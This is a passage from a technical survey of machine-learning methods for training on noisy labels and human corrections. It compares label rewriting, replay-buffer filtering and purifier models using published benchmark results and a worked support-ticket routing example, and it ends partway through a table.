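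Suppose m equals the current prediction for the double-charge ticket, which is 0.1 for "billing" and 0.9 for "technical". Cross-entropy contributes −0.9 to the gradient on the "billing" score, and the added term contributes +0.4λ. With λ = 3, the total is +0.3, so the update makes "billing" less likely. The staff member's correction therefore moves the model in the wrong direction, even though the stored label is still "billing".

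Loss correction, which Patrini and colleagues published in 2017, is the adjusted loss from the first section and uses the noise transition matrix T. With the error rates given there, the probability that staff would choose "billing" for the same ticket is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108. The case where the ticket really is about billing contributes 0.090 of this, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the correction is right is 0.090/0.108 = 0.83. The gradient on the "billing" score is 0.1 − 0.83 = −0.73, the same as for a label rewritten to 0.83. Loss correction therefore rewrites the label implicitly, while bootstrapping does so explicitly. In loss correction, the weight of the observed label depends on the error rates and on the item, whereas bootstrapping uses a fixed β.

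| Method | What triggers a change | What the network trains on | Whether the observed label can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | Every label, at every step | Mix of observed label and current prediction | It never leaves the target |
| Joint optimisation | Every label, after each epoch from a set point on | Average of recent predictions | Only if the predictions return to it |
| PENCIL | Every label, by gradient descent | A learned label distribution | Yes, until the labels are frozen |
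| SEAL | Every label, after each training run | Average prediction over the run | Only if the predictions return to it |
| SELFIE | High loss and consistent recent predictions | The class predicted most often | Yes, if the loss falls or the predictions become inconsistent |
| DivideMix | A probable wrong label, judged by loss | Averaged predictions of both networks | Yes, because each epoch brings a new division |
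| Early-learning regularisation | No label changes | Observed label, with a pull towards past predictions | It stays in place |
| Loss correction with T | No label changes | Observed label, with the loss adjusted for error rates | It stays in place |

### Rewriting compared with discarding

Li and Zhu tested several methods with the same network architecture on CIFAR-10. To imitate human mistakes, they collected human labels for 2,000 of the images, measured which kinds of pictures people confuse, and used that pattern to generate wrong labels for the full dataset. The table shows test accuracy at each method's best epoch.

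| Method | 20% wrong | 50% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| JoCoR (discards high-loss samples) | 88.5% | 76.8% | 25.7% |
| Mixup alone | 89.4% | 76.2% | 33.8% |
| SEAL | 90.3% | 82.4% | 26.5% |
| DivideMix | 91.6% | 89.9% | 31.4% |

At 50% noise, both methods that rewrite labels clearly outperformed JoCoR, which discards samples. DivideMix led JoCoR by 13 points, though it also uses mixup and two networks, so rewriting may not explain the whole difference. At 80% noise, every method failed. Wrong labels outnumbered right ones four to one and followed a pattern, so a network trained on them would mostly rewrite labels incorrectly. SEAL's accuracy fell further, to 16.8%, by the end of training.

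Tanaka and colleagues compared joint optimisation with loss correction that was given the true error rates, T. When 40% of the labels in five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were wrong, loss correction reached 90.3% accuracy at its best epoch but fell to 86.4% by the last. Joint optimisation scored 91.5% and 91.7%. Most of its advantage at the end of training came from avoiding the late decline, which loss correction suffered because knowing the error rates does not stop a network from memorising wrong labels.

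Rewriting looks less impressive on images collected from the web. *Is your noise correction noisy?* (Albert, Arazo and colleagues, 2023) compares published results on three sets of web photographs (aircraft, birds and cars), each with many similar classes.

| Method | Aircraft | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.8% | 64.4% | 60.6% |
| Co-teaching | 79.5% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| SELFIE | 79.3% | 77.2% | 82.9% |
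| PENCIL | 78.8% | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| DivideMix | 82.5% | 74.4% | 84.3% |

Co-teaching, which only discards samples, beat PENCIL on all three sets, and SELFIE and DivideMix on two of the three. One likely reason is that web searches return many pictures that belong to none of the classes, so no available label is correct for them. A support desk that labels messages "billing" or "technical" would have the same problem with a job application.

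### How a wrong rewrite confirms itself

Tanaka and colleagues counted how many labels were still wrong after rewriting. With their symmetric noise, the replacement label was sometimes the true class, so the second column gives the share of labels that were actually wrong.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Wrong before rewriting | Wrong after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, nominally 50% | 45% | 8.2% |
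| Symmetric, nominally 70% | 63% | 13.6% |
| Symmetric, nominally 90% | 81% | 41.7% |
| Structured, 40% in five classes | 20% | 4.8% |
| Structured, 50% in five classes | 25% | 11.9% |

In the last row, people in effect choose "cat" or "dog" with equal probability for every cat and dog, so the labels contain no information about which is which. Confidence helped identify the remaining errors. With 40% structured noise, 99.8% of the rewritten labels with a probability above 0.99 were right, compared with 73.1% of those below 0.9. Labels below 0.9 made up 13% of the total but about 70% of the errors.

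These remaining errors are harder to remove than the original ones. Ordinary wrong labels tend to have a high loss, but a wrong rewrite is the network's own prediction, so its loss is low from the start. Training on it makes the network more confident, so the same label has even stronger support in the next round of rewriting. Albert and colleagues call this confirmation bias. In joint optimisation, the term that rewards confident predictions makes this worse by pushing uncertain wrong predictions towards certainty.

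Label rewriting fails most clearly when it starts too early. When Tanaka and colleagues began rewriting at epoch 0, the network had learned almost nothing, yet its predictions replaced the labels. Validation accuracy under 40% structured noise was 58.4%, compared with 91.3% when rewriting began at epoch 70. Under nominal 70% symmetric noise, it was 38.0% compared with 85.5%. More training did not recover the lost accuracy, because by then the network was learning from its own early predictions.

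Another of their experiments resembles the ticket desk more closely. They labelled CIFAR-10 images by grouping them according to the features of a network trained on another dataset, which made 37.5% of the labels wrong. Although more labels were wrong than with nominal 30% symmetric noise, the training loss was lower, and joint optimisation failed to correct the labels adequately. Such errors follow patterns that a network learns easily, as do the errors a person creates by accepting a plausible wrong answer from the model.

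Albert and colleagues try to catch wrong rewrites by applying the small-loss idea a second time. They first use the loss to find doubtful labels. For each of these images, they average the network's predictions on two slightly altered copies and sharpen the result to get a new label ŷ. The pseudo-loss then compares this label with the prediction p on the unaltered image:

pseudo-loss = −Σ_k ŷ_k log p_k.

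These pseudo-losses also form two humps, so a mixture model can estimate the probability that each rewrite is right, and training uses that probability as the sample's weight. Suppose the two copies of a ticket give "technical" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the original gives 0.88. The paper's sharpening rule squares each class's average probability across the copies and divides by the largest square, which gives a pseudo-loss of about 0.19. If the copies give 0.6 and 0.5 and the original gives 0.55, the pseudo-loss is about 1.13, so the second rewrite would count for less.

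On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 66.3% without rewriting, 74.5% with it, and 75.6% when the pseudo-loss also set the weights. On a set of images with 40% web noise, the figures were 46.4%, 55.1% and 55.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from rewriting, and checking the rewrites added about a point or less. Checking helped more when combined with contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar images similar internal features. There it added 1.2 to 2.1 points across the three kinds of noise tested. It also made the detection of wrong labels more accurate in later epochs.

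The pseudo-loss measures whether the network is confident and consistent, not whether it is right. Albert and colleagues found that wrong rewrites became harder to detect as training went on and confirmation bias increased. For the lockout tickets, the network would predict "technical" on every copy, so the pseudo-loss would be low.

### Rewriting with a small verified set

Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, bring in outside evidence to break this loop. Their method needs a small set of images with verified labels. After a warm-up of 40 epochs on CIFAR, it repeats these steps every five epochs:

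1. Train the classifier on the current rewritten labels, with a second output layer that learns to predict the observed labels, mistakes included.
2. Run the second layer on the verified images to simulate the labels that careless annotators would have given them.
3. On 80% of the verified images, train a small network to recover the true label from the simulated one and the classifier's internal features.
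4. Apply this small network to the noisy data to produce a new set of rewrites.
5. Blend the new rewrites with all the earlier sets and the original labels, using the weights that give the lowest loss on the other 20% of the verified images.

The last step makes rewrites reversible, since the original labels can regain their weight if later rewrites prove worse. Lin and colleagues prove that the best possible blend is never worse on average than the best single set of labels, because a blend can give one set all the weight. But the guarantee assumes ideal weights, and the method has to estimate them from few images (1,000 in the main experiments).

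With 5,000 verified images and 40% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, the method reached 91.1% accuracy at the end of training. The best competing method that used the same verified images reached 85.8%, and standard training reached 54.5%. Early stopping would have closed much of the gap, since standard training reached 82.7% at its best epoch. Under symmetric noise at the same rate, the best epochs were 1.4 points apart (89.3% and 87.9%). On Clothing1M, the method reached 80.2% with the full verified set and 78.2% with a tenth of it, compared with 69.2% for standard training.

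The method's advantage depended on the size of the verified set. On CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, its accuracy was 63.6% with 5,000 verified images, against 59.6% for its closest rival, but with 1,000, or ten per class, it lost by 55.4% to 58.8%. The blending in step 5 mattered most with the smaller set. Under 40% symmetric noise, using only the latest rewrites lowered accuracy with that set from 58.5% to 43.9%, which suggests that a single bad round of rewriting can do lasting harm.

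### When the model overrules the person

Every human correction contradicts the model that made the prediction, so a method that rewrites labels from that model's predictions will treat every correction as doubtful. Whether it should overrule the person depends on how likely each is to be wrong. Let p_b and p_t be the model's probabilities for "billing" and "technical". Using T, a correction from "technical" to "billing" is more likely to be wrong than right when

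0.02 · p_t > 0.90 · p_b,

which means that p_t must be above 0.978. For a correction from "billing" to "technical", the condition is 0.10 · p_b > 0.98 · p_t, so p_b must be above 0.907. The threshold is lower because staff send billing tickets to the technical queue more often than the reverse. On the double-charge ticket, the model's 0.9 for "technical" is not enough to overrule the staff member, and a method that replaces the label with the model's prediction would be making a mistake.

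Overruling a person's label is right when the model has seen many accurately labelled tickets of the same kind and the person has made an isolated mistake. If the model assigns a 0.995 probability of "billing" to the ticket "please resend my invoice" and a clerk moves it to the technical queue, the chance that the clerk is right is only about 5%. Rewriting the label removes an error and keeps a useful example.

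The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities match how often it is right and that staff make errors at the same rate on every ticket of a given class. Neither assumption holds for the lockout tickets, where the model's 0.9 for "technical" reflects how often staff make the mistake. Real datasets contain such patterns too. Chen and colleagues trained a network on half of the Clothing1M images and used it to predict the sellers' labels on the other half. Its predictions differed from those labels only 16% of the time, but the figure would have been at least 38% if the sellers' mistakes had depended only on the type of garment. The network had learned which items sellers mislabel and how, so rewriting labels from its predictions would reproduce many of those mistakes.

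Rewriting also goes wrong when the right answer has changed. Suppose the company decides to send complaints about the invoice page to billing from Monday, and staff correct the first 100 of them. The model is still 98% confident in "technical". If a filter discards all 100 corrections, the model learns nothing from them, but rewriting them to "technical" adds 100 examples of the old rule and makes the model more confident in the answer that staff are trying to change.

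A system that rewrites labels should keep the originals. Hard bootstrapping with β = 0.8 reduces the average target for "billing" on the lockout tickets from 10% to 8%, because it weakens only the labels that contradict the model. If the system starts from the original labels each round, the target stays at 8%. If it overwrites the labels with the blended ones each round, the target shrinks by a fifth every time and is about 1% after ten rounds, which nearly erases the corrections from the few staff who knew the rule.

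## Judging a correction that arrives once

Most of the methods described so far evaluate a label over many passes through a fixed dataset. In deployment, a correction arrives once, and the model available to score it is the serving model. The person has just rejected that model's prediction, so the model cannot give the correction a positive margin.

To see why, let z_k be the serving model's score for class k, and let ŷ be the class it outputs, which is the one with the highest score. A person who disagrees gives a different label, ỹ. The highest score among the other classes is then z_ŷ, so

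margin(ỹ) = z_ỹ − z_ŷ ≤ 0.

The margin is zero only if the two classes tie. If the person confirms the prediction, ỹ and ŷ are the same class, so the margin is that class's score minus the runner-up's and cannot be negative. The sign of the margin therefore depends only on whether the person agreed with the model.

In the earlier example, staff reviewed 1,000 tickets, of which the model had routed 950 correctly. A filter that keeps only labels with a positive margin would sort the staff's labels like this:

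| Staff's label | Right | Wrong | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 931 | 10 | Keeps it |
| Correction | 40 | 19 | Rejects it |

The filter raises selection precision from 97.1% to 98.9%, but it keeps only labels the model had already predicted. It discards the 40 corrections the model could have learned from and keeps the ten wrong confirmations, which make the model more confident in its mistakes.

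When there are two queues, every correction has a higher loss than every confirmation, so a filter that ranks samples by loss rejects corrections first. With more queues, the model's top class may have a low probability, and some corrections then have a lower loss than some confirmations. For example, confirming a class at 0.30 gives a loss of 1.20, while correcting another ticket to a class at 0.35 gives a loss of 1.05. The filter can therefore keep corrections where the model was unsure, but it still rejects corrections of confident mistakes, which are the most useful for training.

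The argument depends on the model outputting its top-scoring class, which a system that samples its answers may not do. It also applies only to the serving model. A second model that has trained on the new labels can give a correction a positive margin, and most of the methods below rely on some version of this.

### A wrong label and a new rule look alike at first

Suppose again that the company starts sending complaints about the invoice page to billing on a Monday. The model is 98% confident that the first such ticket is technical, and a staff member who knows the new rule moves it to billing. The correction has a loss of 3.91 and a margin of −3.89. If a clerk had moved the same ticket to billing by mistake on the previous Friday, the loss and margin would have been the same, because both depend only on the text, the label and the model, which do not differ between the two days. No rule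 that uses only these three things can tell the correct label from the mistake.

Later tickets can. Using the error rates given earlier, staff send 2% of technical tickets to billing by mistake and 90% of billing tickets to billing correctly. Suppose the chance that the rule for this kind of ticket has just changed is 1%. After one correction, Bayes' rule gives

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 31%.

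If staff also move the next complaint about the invoice page to billing, the probability rises to 95%. Waiting for one more ticket therefore removes most of the uncertainty, if the two labels are independent. If the same clerk moved both tickets because of the same misunderstanding, the second label adds almost no evidence.

Waiting also has a drawback, since the serving model keeps misrouting these tickets in the meantime. Systems for noisy streams differ mainly in how long they wait to judge a correction and what they compare it with.

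### Holding samples back and storing only the clean ones

The usual design has a delay buffer for new samples and a separate replay buffer for those that pass a filter. Keeping errors out of the replay buffer matters because a wrong label can lower accuracy on other samples as well as its own. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, found that networks replaying wrong labels forgot earlier tasks faster. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ErrorEraser*, put wrong labels only in the first of several image-classification tasks. The network forgot that task faster than one trained on clean labels and also did worse on the later tasks, whose labels were all correct.

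Kim and colleagues describe their method, Self-Purified Replay, as the first to deal with forgetting and label noise together. It works as follows:

1. New samples collect in a delay buffer, which holds 500 images in the CIFAR-10 experiments.
2. When the buffer is full, an "expert" network trains on the images without their labels. It learns to give altered copies of one image similar features and different images different ones.
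3. The method groups the images by observed label and measures how central each one is to its group.
4. A mixture of two beta distributions, like the one Arazo and colleagues fitted to losses, turns the centrality scores into probabilities that the labels are right. Samples that pass go into the replay buffer.
5. A second network trains on both buffers, again without labels, and the delay buffer is emptied for new samples.

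When the system has to classify something, it copies the second network, adds an output layer and trains the copy on the replay buffer. It uses labels only in steps 3 and 4 and in this last stage.

The centrality of sample v is c_v = (1/λ) · Σ_u a_vu · c_u, where a_vu is the similarity of samples v and u and λ is a constant. A sample is central if it resembles other central samples with the same label. If a clerk files a crash report under billing, it resembles few of the other billing tickets, so it gets a low score. The formula doesn't use a classifier's predictions, so it doesn't penalize a correction for disagreeing with the classifier.

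The filter assumes that the correctly labelled samples form the largest cluster within each label. On the first Monday of the new rule, five of the 100 tickets labelled "billing" might be complaints about the invoice page. These five resemble each other more than they resemble the other 95, so their centrality would probably be low, and the filter would wrongly reject them as mislabelled.

Small buffers make the older filters much weaker. Kim and colleagues applied the averaged margins of Pleiss and colleagues to the same small sets of data and caught only 7% to 46% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset and the noise. Self-Purified Replay caught 54% to 100%. Kim and colleagues also report poor results for a filter based on cross-validation, which scores each sample with a network trained on other samples. This prevents the network from memorising the label it judges, but leaves even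 less data for training.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Kim and colleagues' method reached 43.0% accuracy after five tasks. The best combination of an existing replay method with an existing noise method reached 25.5%, even with 1,000 verified images. But filtering reduced accuracy on WebVision, a set of photographs collected from the web with real labelling errors. The full method reached 40.0% there, while a version that stored samples without filtering them reached 48.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that classes such as "Spiral" and "Cinema" are too abstract for correctly labelled images to form one cluster. A "technical" queue that covers crashes, slow pages and lost passwords may have the same problem.

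Cao and colleagues describe CNLL, a 2022 method by Karim and colleagues, as a filter that uses a model's losses after a warm-up. The margin argument applies to such a filter if the warm-up ends before the new labels arrive, because the model's predictions then contradict the corrections, just as the serving model's do.

The other is PuriDivER, by Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*. Kim and colleagues had called for a replay buffer that was diverse as well as pure, and PuriDivER selects stored samples for both qualities. The purest-looking samples are usually the most typical ones, and a model trained on a buffer full of requests to resend an invoice learns little about unusual billing tickets. Because wrong labels can still enter the buffer, PuriDivER divides it again in every epoch. It first separates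 samples whose labels look right from those whose labels look wrong, then splits the second group by whether the model is confident about them, so that training can treat each of the three groups differently.

Cao and colleagues assume that no filter will catch every error, so they try to remove errors after the model has learned them. Their method estimates the density of each region of the model's feature space, takes samples from the sparsest regions and fine-tunes the model to change its decisions on them. It doesn't need the data from earlier tasks. But it treats unusual samples as probable mistakes, so rare tickets with the right label are at risk here too.

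### Labels that improve while they wait

In some fields, labels become more accurate over time. A file that antivirus programs label harmless today may turn out to be malware next month, once analysts have studied it. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) trains malware detectors on such labels. It cites earlier studies showing that verdicts from services such as VirusTotal, which pools the results of many antivirus engines, can take weeks or months to settle. The system therefore waits one, three or eleven months before adding new samples to the replay buffer and retraining.

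To test this, they flipped between 10% and 80% of the labels and scored the detector from 0 to 1 on how well it found malware in later months. With 5% of the earlier data labelled, its score on AndroZoo, a set of Android apps, fell from 0.83 at 10% noise to 0.56 at 40% and 0.19 at 80%. After the detector was retrained on the delayed labels, it scored between 0.84 and 0.89 at every noise rate.

However, the second set of figures provides little evidence about waiting, because Amalapuram and colleagues assumed that every label was correct after the delay. Their experiment measures how much damage wrong labels do and how much of it correct labels repair, but not how many real labels would have been corrected after a month.

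It does give some idea of how much a long delay hurts performance. On APIGraph, a seven-year set of Android apps, the detector that waited eleven months scored lower than the one that waited one month in 23 of 24 settings and the same in the other. With 20% of the earlier data labelled and 80% noise, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.88 for the one-month detector. Both had equally clean labels, so the difference presumably comes from using them later. The other two datasets showed no such clear pattern.

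Waiting could help at the ticket desk if the billing team sends misfiled tickets back. A system that stores labels after a week would then record the queue where the ticket ended up. If nobody looks at the ticket again, the label is no more reliable after a week than on the first day. A label can also go out of date in the buffer. A complaint about the invoice page might be correctly labelled "technical" on the Friday before the rule changes, but that label is wrong by the time the system stores it a week later.

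### Checking stored samples against their neighbours

Wrong labels in the replay buffer can also distort which samples the system replays. The system can replay only part of the buffer at each update, and a common rule is to choose the samples whose loss the update would raise most, on the assumption that the model is about to forget them. If a stored label is wrong, a rise in its loss may mean that the model is moving towards the true label. The rule would then select that sample, and replaying it would undo the improvement.

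Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, propose a method called SPHERE that compares each sample with similar ones in the buffer. It first calculates how much a trial update would change the loss on every candidate sample. It then replaces each change δ_i with an average over the neighbourhood:

(δ_i + n_i · a_i) / (1 + n_i).

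Here a_i is the average change among the neighbours, weighted by their similarity to the sample, and n_i is the sum of those weights.

Suppose a trial update raises the loss on a misfiled ticket by 0.9 but lowers the loss on similar tickets by 0.1 on average. If the misfiled ticket has a weight of 1 and the similar tickets have a total weight of 3, the averaged change is (0.9 − 0.3)/4 = 0.15. For a group of similar tickets whose losses all rise by 0.4, the average stays at 0.4, so the group now has priority over the single ticket. SPHERE then shifts replay towards such groups, with a penalty for moving it between samples that are far apart, and mixes the result with ordinary random replay.

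Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with symmetric noise and a single pass through the data. The methods in the first three rows train separately on the stored samples, which gives them an advantage over plain replay.

| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDumb (no noise filter) | 17.7% | 12.5% | 7.4% |
| PuriDivER | 38.6% | 37.2% | 32.2% |
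| PuriDivER with SPHERE | 39.2% | 39.1% | 36.2% |
| Plain replay | 14.3% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Plain replay with SPHERE | 15.7% | 12.2% | 8.0% |

Comparing GDumb with PuriDivER suggests that handling the noise in the buffer helps far more than choosing carefully what to replay from it. Adding SPHERE gains up to four further points. With clean labels, its effect was mixed, and one of the three replay methods it was added to lost accuracy on both image datasets.

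The averaging works when neighbouring samples have unrelated errors. Sun and colleagues note that their mathematical guarantee does not cover systematic corruption, because averaging does not remove errors that similar samples share. A change of rule would cause a related problem. If staff started sending complaints about the invoice page to billing, training on their corrections would raise the loss on every stored ticket with the old label. Because these tickets are neighbours and their losses would rise together, SPHERE would treat the increase as forgetting and replay the old tickets more often.

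### A purifier that trains on the new labels

Yang and colleagues, whose formal setting the first section described, combine several of these ideas in a method called RiCL. A separate model, the purifier, filters the labels. The main model then trains on the labels that pass and uses the remaining texts without their labels.

The purifier starts each round from its previous state and trains on a full delay buffer, which holds 200 samples in one experiment and 1,000 in the other. It uses generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the observed label and q is a number between 0 and 1. This loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and it equals 1 − p when q is 1. Its gradient on the label's score is −p^q · (1 − p). With q = 0.7, the correction on the double-charge ticket has a gradient of −0.18, compared with −0.90 under cross-entropy. One contradicting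 label therefore moves the purifier very little, and it takes a number of similar ones to change its prediction. (The formula in the paper is a two-class logistic loss with the wrong sign, which would train the purifier to contradict the labels. It is presumably a misprint.)

After this training, the purifier computes the margin of every observed label and treats labels with a margin of zero or more as clean and the rest as noisy. The same sign rule rejects every correction under the serving model, but it can work here because the purifier has already trained on the corrections. If the buffer contains a dozen double-charge tickets that staff moved to billing, training on them can raise the margin of "billing" on such a ticket from −2.2 to above zero.

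A positive margin can also mean that the purifier has memorised the label, which is a danger with 200 samples. The second check offers some protection, because the updated purifier scores the held samples again when the next buffer is full. Samples judged clean both times go into a clean replay buffer, and those judged noisy both times go into a noisy one. RiCL discards samples whose margin has changed sign.

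The table follows three tickets through the process. The margins under the serving model come from earlier examples, and the other figures are invented.

| Ticket | Serving model | First check | Second check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double charge, rightly moved to billing, with many similar corrections | −2.2 | +0.8 | +1.5 | Stored as clean |
| "Please resend my invoice", moved to technical by mistake | −5.3 | −4.6 | −4.9 | Stored as noisy |
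| Complaint about the invoice page, moved to billing on the first day of the new rule | −3.9 | −1.2 | +0.7 | Discarded |

The result in the last row is a side effect of the second check. A label that follows a new rule changes from noisy to clean when the purifier learns the rule, and RiCL treats that change as a sign that the label is unreliable, so it loses the earliest examples of every new rule. Later examples pass both checks, so little is lost if such tickets keep coming, but a rare kind of ticket may never appear often enough for its labels to pass.

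### How the main model uses the two groups

The main model trains on the clean samples in two stages, first with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and then with a form of preference training. For each sample, RiCL draws five alternative labels at random, with the more probable ones drawn more often, and trains the model to prefer the person's label to each of them. The loss for one alternative y′ is

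−log σ(log p(ỹ | x) − log p(y′ | x)) = −log [p(ỹ | x) / (p(ỹ | x) + p(y′ | x))].

With two queues, the denominator is 1 and the loss is exactly cross-entropy. With more queues, it focuses training on the confusions the model is most likely to make. Suppose the model gives billing 0.10, technical 0.70, accounts 0.15 and refunds 0.05, and the right label is billing. RiCL would draw "technical" as the alternative 78% of the time, with a loss of 2.08 for that pair. It would draw "refunds" 6% of the time, with a loss of 0.41.

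For samples marked as noisy, RiCL ignores the label. It makes four altered copies of each text by replacing, inserting, swapping or deleting words, and trains the main model to give the copies similar internal representations. Ignoring the label keeps a wrong correction from doing harm, but when a rejected correction was right, the model learns from the ticket's text without learning which label the ticket should have.

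### What the purifier contributed

Yang and colleagues tested RiCL on Tacred and Fewrel, two datasets for naming the relation between two people, places or things in a sentence. They divided each dataset into ten tasks. The table shows results on Tacred with 20% symmetric noise. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on a task from the end of training on that task to the end of training on all ten.

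| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training, with no replay or filter | 64.69% | 30.44 |
| Replay | 66.37% | 16.93 |
| Replay with JoCoR | 72.98% | 15.00 |
| I-LoRA with a noise-resistant loss | 74.31% | 5.88 |
| RiCL without the purifier | 81.16% | 6.82 |
| RiCL without contrastive training on noisy samples | 82.41% | 4.51 |
| RiCL without preference training | 82.53% | 6.32 |
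| RiCL | 82.70% | 1.69 |
| All tasks at once, with a noise-resistant loss | 84.02% | – |

RiCL beat the best combined baseline by 8.4 points. That baseline paired I-LoRA, a method for limiting forgetting when fine-tuning a language model, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Without the purifier, which Yang and colleagues call the indispensable backbone of the method, RiCL still led by 6.9 points. Removing the purifier had a larger effect on forgetting, which rose by about five points, but removing preference training raised it by nearly as much.

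Removing any one of the three components lowered accuracy on Tacred by at most 1.5 points, and the three drops add up to 2.0 points, which leaves most of the lead unexplained. The components may partly substitute for one another, or the lead may come from something all the versions share, such as how they are fine-tuned. On Fewrel the whole lead was smaller, at 2.9 points, and removing the purifier lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

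Methods designed for fixed datasets did badly on Tacred when the noise rose to 40%. Replay with JoCoR reached 58.43%, less than sequential training without a filter (59.66%), and I-LoRA with JoCoR reached 52.61%. RiCL stayed near 79%. The low scores may have come from training the networks repeatedly on the wrong labels among just 800 stored samples. The paper does not report a result for replay alone at this noise rate, so we cannot tell whether JoCoR made the results worse or failed to repair damage done by replay. On Fewrel at 40% noise, replay with JoCoR scored six points higher than sequential training.

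Some results differ between the paper's tables. RiCL's accuracy on Tacred at 40% noise is 79.58% in one table, with forgetting of −3.81, but 78.69% in others, with forgetting of 3.7. The result for I-LoRA with JoCoR on Fewrel at 20% noise is 65.81% in one table and 76.95% in another. RiCL ranks first whichever figures are right, but the tables don't show how much results vary across repeated runs, so differences of a point or two between versions of RiCL may mean little.

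The simulated feedback is a more serious limit. Its wrong labels were random, which is the kind of noise the purifier is designed to catch. The mix of labels was also much more favourable than at a ticket desk. When a new task began, the model had never trained on most of the task's relations, so a large share of the labels must have contradicted its predictions. At 20% noise, four out of five labels were right, so the purifier had plenty of good evidence for each new relation. In the 1,000-ticket example, only 59 labels contradict the model, and 19 of those are wrong. If the 40 correct ones are spread over many kinds of ticket, there may be too few of any one kind to turn a margin positive.

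### Corrections that no available answer explains

Robots that learn from physical corrections face a similar problem. When a person moves a robot's arm, the robot has to work out what the person wanted. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes an approach that Bobu and colleagues introduced in 2020. A robot considers only a limited set of objectives, and a person may be correcting it for a reason outside that set. The robot therefore weights each correction by how well the objectives in the set explain the correction.

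Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee and can represent only two aims, staying close to the table and keeping away from people. Someone pushes its arm down towards the table. This contradicts the robot's current path, but a stronger preference for staying low explains it well, so the robot gives the correction full weight. Someone else twists the robot's wrist to keep the cup level. Neither aim explains the twist, so the robot gives this correction little weight, because learning from it might lead to a false conclusion about height or distance.

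This avoids the problem with the margin argument. The sign rule compares a correction with the serving model's current answer, so every correction fails by definition. Here, a correction can contradict the robot's current answer and still count in full, as long as some other objective explains it. The ticket router has no direct equivalent, since it can output any queue for any text. It would need a set of candidate routing rules, so that it could check whether any of them would send this ticket to billing.

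The timing of a correction is also known as soon as it arrives. Wang and colleagues found that knowing when a person stepped in helped a model infer the intended goal from the first movement of the correction, but added little when the model used the correction's endpoint, which gave a more precise estimate. They also cite their earlier finding that people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seemed more competent. If the same is true of staff who review a good model's answers, the share of corrections that are wrong would rise with the model's accuracy even faster than in the earlier calculation, which assumed constant error rates.

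Giving less weight to unexplained corrections does not separate mistakes from new information. An accidental knock and a deliberate twist to keep the cup level are equally hard to explain using only height and distance. The robot largely ignores both, and will keep spilling coffee until someone adds the cup's angle to the features it can represent.

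## Why consistent errors escape the filters

Holding a correction back, comparing it with its neighbours and scoring it with a second model all help when a mistake stands out from the labels on similar items. If most people make the same mistake on the same kind of item, the wrong label becomes the usual one and the right label stands out instead. The ideal network described earlier, whose outputs match how often people choose each label, shows when this happens.

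### From frequent errors to universal ones

In the earlier example, staff sent 30% of billing tickets to the technical queue and 20% of technical tickets to billing, and every wrong label had a higher loss than every right one. Now suppose they send 60% of billing tickets to the technical queue, while the other error rate stays at 20%. For a billing ticket, the ideal network outputs 0.4 for billing and 0.6 for technical. A right "billing" label then has a loss of 0.916, and a wrong "technical" label has a loss of 0.511.

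Suppose a filter ranks 1,000 technical and 1,000 billing tickets together by loss. It is set to the true error rate of 40%, so it discards the 800 tickets with the highest loss. It first removes the 200 technical tickets labelled "billing", which each have a loss of 1.609, then all 400 correctly labelled billing tickets, and finally 200 of the 600 billing tickets labelled "technical". The remaining 1,200 tickets are all labelled "technical". Selection precision has risen from 60% to 67%, but a model trained on these tickets would never predict "billing".

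Ranking within each observed label still works. Among tickets labelled "billing", the right labels have a loss of 0.916 and the wrong ones 1.609. Among those labelled "technical", the losses are 0.223 and 0.511 respectively. The order is more fragile than in the original example, because it holds only if every probability is within 0.1 of its ideal value, compared with 0.25 there.

In the second step, staff also start sending half of the technical tickets to billing, so they now label 40% of billing tickets and 50% of technical tickets correctly. A correct "billing" label still has a loss of 0.916, but a wrong one has a loss of 0.693, so wrong labels now have the lower loss within the billing label too. The same is true within the technical label, where correct labels have a loss of 0.693 and wrong ones 0.511. A filter that keeps the lowest-loss tickets in each group, up to the number that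 are correctly labelled (400 of the 900 labelled "billing" and 500 of the 1,100 labelled "technical"), would keep only wrong labels.

A formula from Zhu, Zhang and Ren explains the reversal. Let η(x) be the probability that ticket x belongs to billing, ρ_b the share of billing tickets that staff mislabel, and ρ_t the share of technical tickets that they mislabel. Then

p(ỹ = billing | x) = (1 − ρ_b − ρ_t) · η(x) + ρ_t.

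In the first step, the bracket is 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2, so staff still choose "billing" more often for billing tickets than for technical ones. In the second, it is 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, so they choose "billing" less often for billing tickets than for technical ones. Zhu, Zhang and Ren's method learns from a verified set as well as from noisy labels, but its guarantee still requires the two error rates to sum to less than one for every item.

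Few support desks misfile more than half of their tickets overall, but a desk can easily misfile more than half of one kind. The third step uses the careful staff from the first section, who misfile 100 of 1,000 billing tickets and 20 of 1,000 technical ones. Suppose 50 of the 100 misfiled billing tickets are refund disputes. Under the company's rules, refund disputes belong in billing, but staff send every one to the technical queue. The other 50 errors are slips scattered over the remaining 950 billing tickets.

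| Ticket | Observed label | Number | Loss under the ideal network |
|---|---|---|---|
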